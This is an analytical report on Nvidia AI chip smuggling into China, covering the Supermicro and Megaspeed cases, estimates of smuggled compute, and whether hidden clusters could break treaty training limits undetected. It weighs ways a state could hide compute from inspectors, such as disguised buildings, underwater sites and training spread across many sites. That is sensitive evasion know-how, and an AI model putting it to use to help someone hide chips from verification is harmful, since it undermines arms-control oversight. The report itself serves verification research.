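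American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and on 8 December 2026 they connected it to the Supermicro case. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors add a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the charges against Liaw and Chang. They allege that the three diverted servers partly for Megaspeed and its customers, and that Shao paid for the servers and coordinated their shipment to China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors also say that Shao's own companies placed orders to hide the real customers, and that one of these companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

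The new allegations also suggest that banning one customer may achieve little. Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025. Prosecutors allege, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), that after Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks, Liaw asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If each server held eight chips, the order would have included more than 8,000 chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025, but prosecutors say that in July Liaw was urging Shao to order another 256 servers.

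Shao is a fugitive. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with export controls.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report assumed that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different companies, and treated the 50,000 missing chips and the $2.5 billion of servers as separate cases. They may well be separate, but some of the servers in the Supermicro case now appear to have been meant for Megaspeed's customers. Adding the two figures together therefore risks counting some machines twice.

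### Brokers inside China

Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly, because Chinese law does not forbid it. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

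Some dealers are much bigger. The *Financial Times* reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips during the months of 2025 when the United States also restricted sales of the H20 to China. By then the chip most in demand was the B200, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips typically resell for up to 1.5 or 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, about 2,000 chips priced by the manufacturer at some $50 million had a resale value of $103 million. That margin can pay for several intermediaries, a shell company and a warehouse.

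In all the diversion cases that Epoch AI collected, the chips passed through middlemen. A customer in China can therefore get a working cluster without dealing with anyone who lied to an American seller. The dealers have to advertise, so journalists can see that restricted chips are reaching China. Tracing a chip to the legal sale it came from is much harder, particularly after someone has changed its labels.

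A manufacturer's own checks can extend to the site where its chips are installed. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. According to a press report that Epoch AI quotes, the order was so large that Nvidia required its staff to inspect the site and make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the deal, for 2,400 chips, among its cases of diversion.

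### What Nvidia says

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Hsu pleaded guilty that October.

Huang gave a different account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, shortly after he had briefly resigned and been reinstated by Nvidia's board. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

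Huang told the senators that the supply chain was too complicated to track and that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). His account fits the Supermicro case fairly well, since Supermicro was Nvidia's customer and Company-1 was Supermicro's. It fits Megaspeed less well, because press reports suggest that Megaspeed bought some of its chips directly from Nvidia.

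Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling at Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after its inspectors began to suspect that Megaspeed did not want them to look in every box. Huang also acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to the board or the government. He denied giving her any confidential information.

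Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. This closely matches the legal test and concerns only what Nvidia believed when it made each sale, so it could be true even if all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are in China. The indictment five days later does not contradict it, since it charges Shao, Liaw and Chang but not Nvidia. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed its quarterly report to investors while it examines possible export violations.

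### Orderly records and missing hardware

In each of the big cases, the paperwork looked in order while the hardware moved. Supermicro's files named a customer, an end user and a delivery address for the servers that Company-1 bought. Hao Global's shipping papers described something other than what was shipped. Megaspeed's import records may be entirely accurate, and the discrepancy appeared only when Nvidia counted machines in the data centres. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document tracing alone would work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

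Sales records would still give treaty inspectors a place to start. If inspectors in 2025 had compared them with a register of declared chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, they would have been led to Company-1 and its warehouses. They would have found boxes with the right labels there and, if the staging went as prosecutors describe, machines with plausible serial numbers.

If a private smuggler or a cheating government set up replica servers and inspectors mistook them for working ones, the inspectors would record the replicas as declared chips. Their count of unaccounted-for chips would then be too low by the number of chips the replicas had replaced.

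## How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, because successful smuggling is rarely recorded. Researchers instead estimate the total from the part that has been discovered. Epoch AI made one estimate from known cases of diversion and another from the Chinese market where dealers resell the chips. The two should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. The combined estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

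Both use Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of values, and a computer picks a value from each range at random, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval. Epoch AI had to choose many of the ranges by judgement, so the interval's reliability depends on those choices.

### Starting from known cases

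Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, which excludes attempts known to have failed, adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro servers (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost nine-tenths of that total. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips.

Most of these allegations are unproven, so Epoch AI discounts them and then divides by the share of all smuggling that it thinks has been detected:

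smuggled compute = compute in known cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

The table shows the result at four detection rates. The middle column uses the full 282,000, and the last uses 153,000, a rough reconstruction of what remains after Epoch AI's main discounts.

| Share detected | Total if every allegation is true | Total after rough discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
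| 25% | 1.13 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |

The estimate is most sensitive to the detection rate when that rate is low. In the middle column, lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes fewer than 800,000.

Epoch AI's median from this method is 530,000 (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million), less than half the 1.13 million that simple division gives at 25%. The discounts explain most of the difference. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, with a midpoint of 106,000, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, with a midpoint of 56,000. The other cases add about 30,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which lowers the total to 153,000. Dividing that total by 25% gives about 610,000. The remaining gap between this figure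 and Epoch AI's median probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and the shapes of the ranges in the simulation.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. The simulation probably uses the second, because the note's median of 24.5% matches a lognormal distribution (a bell curve with a long tail of high values) with a 90% interval of 10–60%, since √(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245. A range of 10–80% would give a median of 28%. The choice of range mostly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate.

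The evidence for a detection rate near 25% comes from other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the earlier deals. This argument is reasonable for a company that kept invoices, but less so for a trader who smuggled a few dozen chips and closed the business.

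Applying one detection rate to schemes of every size is also questionable. A 25% rate assumes three undetected chips for every detected one, so the Supermicro case alone would imply another 420,000 H100-equivalents before any discount. If investigators are much more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than a small one, most of the large schemes may already be known, and dividing by 25% would exaggerate the total.

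However, at least one other large scheme may have gone unnoticed. In November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reported that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive unrelated to Nvidia's chief executive, helped arrange shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says the companies involved moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know Alice Huang. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, so they would amount to a similar number of H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined.

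Some of these chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought, and some may never have entered China, since the network also supplied remote access to chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the Korean broadcast it summarises did not establish how much physically arrived.

Even if all 240,000 were new, the estimate wouldn't necessarily need to rise. At a fixed detection rate of 25%, they would add 960,000 to the total. But finding them would also mean that investigators had detected a larger share of the smuggling. If the true total was 660,000 all along, known cases would have risen from 43% of it to 79%.

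The Megaspeed entry has become more doubtful. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, though Grunewald points out that it hasn't said how many it found there. Nvidia also told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied holding any of Megaspeed's servers. Without Megaspeed, the rough estimate above falls from 610,000 to about 430,000.

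### Starting from sellers in China

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI took most of the 2024 inputs from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist started from the roughly 70 dealers that the *Wall Street Journal* had found online and assumed that the true number might be half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. News reports suggested that a dealer might sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

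The middle of these ranges is about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips in 2024. Some buyers arrange their own imports, and Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers. Dividing by 82% gives about 145,000 smuggled chips in total. Using the low ends of both ranges would give only 8,000 chips, and using the high ends would give 1.8 million.

Both inputs are hard to estimate. One dealer may run several online shops, and another may advertise chips it doesn't have. Reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, but the largest dealers may not advertise at all. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock some sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

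For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the United States restricted the H20. It assumed that dealers' sales rise and fall together to some extent. If every dealer had the same sales in a given run of the simulation, the range of totals would be unrealistically wide. If their sales were completely independent, high and low values would cancel out and the range would be too narrow. The resulting median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

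Epoch AI combines the methods by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the known cases. The combined median, 660,000, is nevertheless closer to the 700,000 from the method with less weight, because both sets of results include some very high values that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. But five of the cases appear in the evidence for both methods, and the $1 billion of sales that the *Financial Times* reported for the H20 months may include some of the Supermicro servers.

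### How far other estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In a 2023 report for CNAS, they had guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly a few thousand, and estimated a 50% chance of more than 12,500 in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their 2025 model gives a 75% chance that smuggling in 2024 went only through small shell companies, and a 20% chance that it also went through cloud companies buying in bulk. The largest cases to become public since then involve bulk buyers.

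ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, but it must be from spring 2026, since it uses the Supermicro charges of March 2026. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
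| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first row is lower than 140,000 because Grunewald and Fist thought about a third of the chips were A100s, an older and slower model, and Epoch AI converted their figure to H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of the same 140,000 chips as a full H100. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ mainly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half were Blackwells, each worth around 2.5 H100s.

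These estimates overlap, but they share sources, so they don't confirm one another. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's ranges for dealers and sales. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI relied on the Supermicro charges and the *Financial Times* report. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

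A single case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges, although the charges didn't change how many servers were in China.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price of the Supermicro servers. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips, and the comparison covers only one route, but it suggests that a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible.

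Researchers who count only individually documented chips find far fewer smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. At $25,000 a chip, that would be fewer than 600 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named explicitly in the records it could get.

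### The share of China's compute

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the world's. Its figures also imply that China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. The smuggled share of China's compute is therefore about 19% at the bottom of the 90% interval and 57% at the top.

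ChinaTalk's figures give a smaller share. It estimates that China had 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports and 904,000 of domestic chips, which makes the smuggled chips 25% of the compute inside the country. The share falls to 16% if the chips Chinese companies rent abroad are included. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, though they thought anything from 1% to 40% was possible.

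These shares all depend on how each type of chip is weighted. The H20 is slow but has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips probably make up less than a third of China's capacity to run models and more than a third of its capacity to train them.

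Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is fair enough relative to the world's compute, of which smuggled chips make up 3%, but much harder to defend relative to the compute China has.

### What the estimates leave out

None of these estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI saw reasons smuggling might fall, including the disruption of several large operations and looser export controls, but was unsure how many chips would be sold legally. Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by early November. That may be too low, since Nvidia soon afterwards reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales for the quarter. Either way, China's demand for better chips has probably persisted, and any chips smuggled in 2026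 would have to be added to the 660,000.

Rented compute is also excluded. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute Chinese companies can use abroad is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. Excluding rented chips is reasonable for an agreement that counts chips, because Malaysia could declare a chip in a Malaysian data centre regardless of who was renting it.

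A more serious omission is the processors TSMC made for Huawei, which have led to a US investigation of TSMC. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million, enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that is roughly 580,000 to 860,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling. Studies of smuggling treat these as Chinese chips, but an inspector who looked only at Chinese factories would miss them.

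A worldwide count would also have to include smuggling to other countries. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

### What an inspector would still not know

Suppose China joined an agreement and declared 400,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips from 2024 and 2025. That might be all of them, since Epoch AI's interval starts at 290,000, but the interval also allows for another 1.2 million undeclared. Inspectors would have reason to keep looking, but they could not use such a wide estimate to determine whether they had found all the chips.

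Estimates of how many chips were smuggled don't show where the chips are. A *New York Times* investigation, carried by The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. At eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips, less than 1% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. Grunewald and Fist note that the researchers who uncovered large-scale chip smuggling to Russia relied on Russian military hardware that Ukrainian soldiers had collected. Nobody in China has a similar reason to help, and Chinese law and an agreement with the United States reportedly limit what American officials can investigate there.

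Finding a chip's owner may not reveal who uses it. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes, a subsidiary of an online liquor seller sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents them inside China to the AI company Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are accurate, an inspector who checked only AI companies' purchases would miss these servers.

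The number of smuggled chips that still work is unknown too. ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and Nvidia doesn't service smuggled clusters. But GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned chips, so some chips that owners had written off may be running again, possibly on a different board with a different serial number.

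## What a hidden cluster could do, and whether it would be found

A hidden cluster is a group of connected AI chips that nobody has declared and that is large enough to fall under an agreement. The danger depends on how quickly it could complete a forbidden training run and whether inspectors would find it before then. A larger cluster could finish the run sooner, but it would also be easier for inspectors to find.

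### How long a breach would take

A simple formula gives the time a cluster needs to break a training limit:

time to breach = threshold ÷ (number of chips × effective FLOP per second per chip)

A chip's effective speed is lower than its peak speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The tables in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty imply an effective speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100, half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. For 6,600 H100s and a limit of 10^24 FLOP:

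10^24 ÷ (6,600 × 10^15) ≈ 150,000 seconds, or 42 hours

The table repeats this for three clusters and for the lowest and highest of the proposed bans on training.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the most that the Scher draft leaves unmonitored | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 6,600, or 1% of the estimated smuggled stock | 42 hours | 4.8 years |
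| 660,000, the whole estimated smuggled stock | 25 minutes | 17.5 days |

So a training run on 1% of the smuggled chips could exceed the lower limit in about two days but would take nearly five years to exceed the higher one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025. At the same speed, 6,600 H100s could do that in about four months, though their owner would also need data and skilled staff.

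A hidden cluster would break the Scher draft's limits sooner if it continued training an existing model, because the draft caps such training at 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 6,600 H100s would reach that cap in about four hours. Even 16 H100s, which anyone could keep without monitoring, would reach it in ten weeks.

A real training run suggests that 10^15 FLOP per second is optimistic. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters. The run uses 11 racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips and needs about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The racks amount to about 1,800 H100-equivalents, so the formula gives 17 days. Marin planned for about three months, which implies roughly a fifth of the assumed speed. The run is probably slower partly because the model uses only 23 billion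 of its parameters at a time and has to move a lot of data between chips.

At Marin's speed, 6,600 H100-equivalents would pass the lower limit in nine days and the higher one in 24 years. Marin's run is nearly three times the limit in the Scher draft. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history, but it needs fewer than 800 chips.

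Nobody is likely to attempt a five-year run. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who waits can use better chips and methods and still finish earlier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the longest sensible run at:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Recent rates give a limit of about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that a treaty that slowed all three would raise the limit to about two years. Even at the optimistic speed, a cheat would need roughly 15,600 H100s, or 2.4% of the estimated smuggled stock, to complete 10^27 FLOP in two years.

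### Whether scattered chips could work together

These times apply only if all the chips work on the same run. Smuggled chips are often scattered across China in small lots, and many of their owners bought them to run a business. A government that wanted to use them for a secret project would have to take them over and either move them to one site or connect them where they were.

Training a model on chips at distant sites used to be impractical. In conventional training, the chips exchange results after every step, so a delay at one site holds up all the others. In a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging changes with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version that removes most of the remaining waiting. Once enough sites have reported, a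 central program merges their changes, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. If one site fails, the others keep training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In benchmark tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run, which matters because a smuggled stock would include different chip models.

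However, Google was connecting its own data centres, and 12 billion parameters is small for a current model. Large companies have gone further, using big sites. Kryś and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that several frontier models have already been trained with compute from more than one data centre. Epoch AI argues in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that even very large training runs don't need a single continuous site.

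Training across small sites on ordinary internet connections is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models at the time. Covenant-72B, the largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman found, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the Scher draft's limit and 1/2,000 of the loosest limit.

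Rahman's simulations suggest that training spread across many small, unregistered sites could pass every existing or proposed compute threshold, though the compute lost rises steeply with the size of the run. In most of the simulated runs, the largest loss comes from combining copies of the model that have drifted apart, which leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute useful. But the estimates of this loss come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, far below the scale of the largest simulated runs. Rahman considers the general finding robust and the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

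Mueller, whom Ansari cites, goes further and argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all computing infrastructure. Ansari takes the objection seriously and warns that frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade. But a training run scattered across sites still needs AI chips, and it needs more of them than a run at a single site because it uses them less efficiently. Rahman therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves, which would make a scattered run harder to supply.

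Rahman recommends limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Each site in a scattered run normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model or a more awkward division of the work. Scher and colleagues' draft now limits memory to the equivalent of 16 H100s. Rahman expects such a limit to make evasion more expensive but still possible.

### What is visible at each size

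The smallest site that inspectors can find depends mostly on how the site is cooled and powered. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gives off as much heat. It fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs a row of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant beside it. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a lot of cooling stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think such images reliably reveal sites above this size if nobody has tried to disguise them.

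A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is cooled by long metal boxes on the roof or beside the building, the same equipment that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and is cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside, and the aircraft and drones need permission to enter a country's airspace.

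Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10-megawatt boundary with a test of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are a small sample. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained no missed site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the range that includes the cluster of 6,600 H100s, at about 6.6 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below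 100.

A lower training limit therefore makes it easier to hide a cluster that could break it. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a single-site cluster would need at least 15,600 H100s to finish a forbidden run within two years, and a cluster that large would show up in satellite images unless someone had hidden it. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 H100s in a building that looks like a supermarket could finish a forbidden run in 12 days.

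### Deliberate concealment

If a state actively hides its chips, a cluster's size is a much weaker guide to whether it would be found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. They expect about a million chips to remain untraced, which sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

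The sea is one possible hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Microsoft sank a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and raised it two years later. Fewer than 1% of the servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but none contained GPUs. Microsoft has since ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater modules off Hainan, each with about 400 servers.

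Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment. Existing submarine cables could carry that much power, and seawater would make cooling easier. (At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the cluster of 6,600 would draw almost 10 megawatts, right at the boundary of what satellites reliably reveal.)

Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have about two an hour. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by unplugging and cleaning a network connector. They cannot do that inside a sealed capsule, so the owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

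A working underwater site would be hard to detect. Most of its heat would disperse before reaching the surface. Its transformers would hum, but so do those on ships, wind farms and pumping stations. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum, which would usually put the sensor inside the suspected state's territorial waters.

The construction would be much easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same skills as the capsules. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Commercial vessels carry transponders, and satellites could monitor both the shipyards and the ships, but this would not help if a state had finished building before the monitoring began.

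Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but unlikely, because a cheating state has easier options on land. It could build underground and pass the work off as mining, or put the chips in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. The study assumes a very large cluster. If the agreement set a low limit on training, a cheating state would need far fewer chips. Underwater repairs would then be less of a problem, but a cluster that small would also be easy to hide in a warehouse.

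### Power records, informants and interviews

An AI cluster uses electricity day and night with little variation, unlike most commercial buildings. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could look for this pattern and then visit the customer. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, for example, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. They add that satellites can detect large transmission lines and the work of burying them.

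But power use alone is a weak clue, because many legitimate sites also use a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At 100 kilowatts, the candidates include millions of ordinary businesses. A state could also generate its own electricity on site or give inspectors false records. Power records are most useful when combined with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may still use far more electricity than an ordinary building would.

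Informants and interviews can expose a hidden cluster of any size. Besides researchers, a cluster needs technicians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers. Inspectors could ask people in these jobs about sites missing from the register. A project split across several sites is more exposed than one at a single site because somebody has to install and maintain the equipment at each location.

Researchers disagree about how much informants would help against a government. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as "very useful" for checks between states, at every cluster size. They argue that states would sign such a treaty only if many people were worried about AI, and that some of those people would be working on any secret project. Rahman rates the programmes high against private cheats but low against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach staff in another.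 Rewards such as those in a US bill on chip smuggling would have the same limitation.

Rahman's view seems the safer basis for planning. An employee of a private firm can report it to the authorities at home, while an employee of a secret state project would have to contact foreign inspectors at great personal risk. Scher and colleagues' own ratings partly reflect this difference. They consider interviews very useful to a government searching its own territory for all but the smallest clusters, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors.

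### The timetable for finding clusters

Scher and colleagues' timetable starts with the largest clusters, which are the fastest and also the easiest to find. The table compares that timetable with the time each size of cluster would need for a forbidden run, and with the researchers' ratings of satellite and aerial images.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Found and registered by | Usefulness of satellite and aerial images |
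|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 | very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | somewhat useful |
| 100 | 4 months | day 100 | none |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | none |

On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. This is realistic only if governments were already tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement began, as Scher and colleagues expect. By day 10, investigators would have questioned server makers, their sales networks and the people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would have widened the search to start-ups and research organisations.

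The timetable would give authorities ten days to find a cluster of 1,000 H100s, just less than the cluster would need to complete a forbidden run. They would have the same ten days to find a cluster of 5,000, which could finish in a little over two days, or about 12 days at the slower speed of the Marin run. Scher and colleagues also mention a slower timetable, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 and another 30 for those above 10,000, but warn that a gradual approach would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

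A government that searches honestly could probably meet many of these deadlines for chips on its own territory. The timetable is much less informative about a government that is hiding its own cluster. For this reason, Scher and colleagues expect foreign inspectors to keep using satellites, inspections and interviews to look for secret state projects after the two years end.

Inspectors would also have to look for the cluster itself rather than wait for signs of a training run. Most of the traffic from training stays inside the building, and 6,600 H100s could finish the run in two days. But the chips and the people maintaining them would be there for months or years before and after it.

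If inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory onward, the hidden stock would stop growing and would shrink as chips wore out. Each remaining chip could still become more dangerous as training methods improved.

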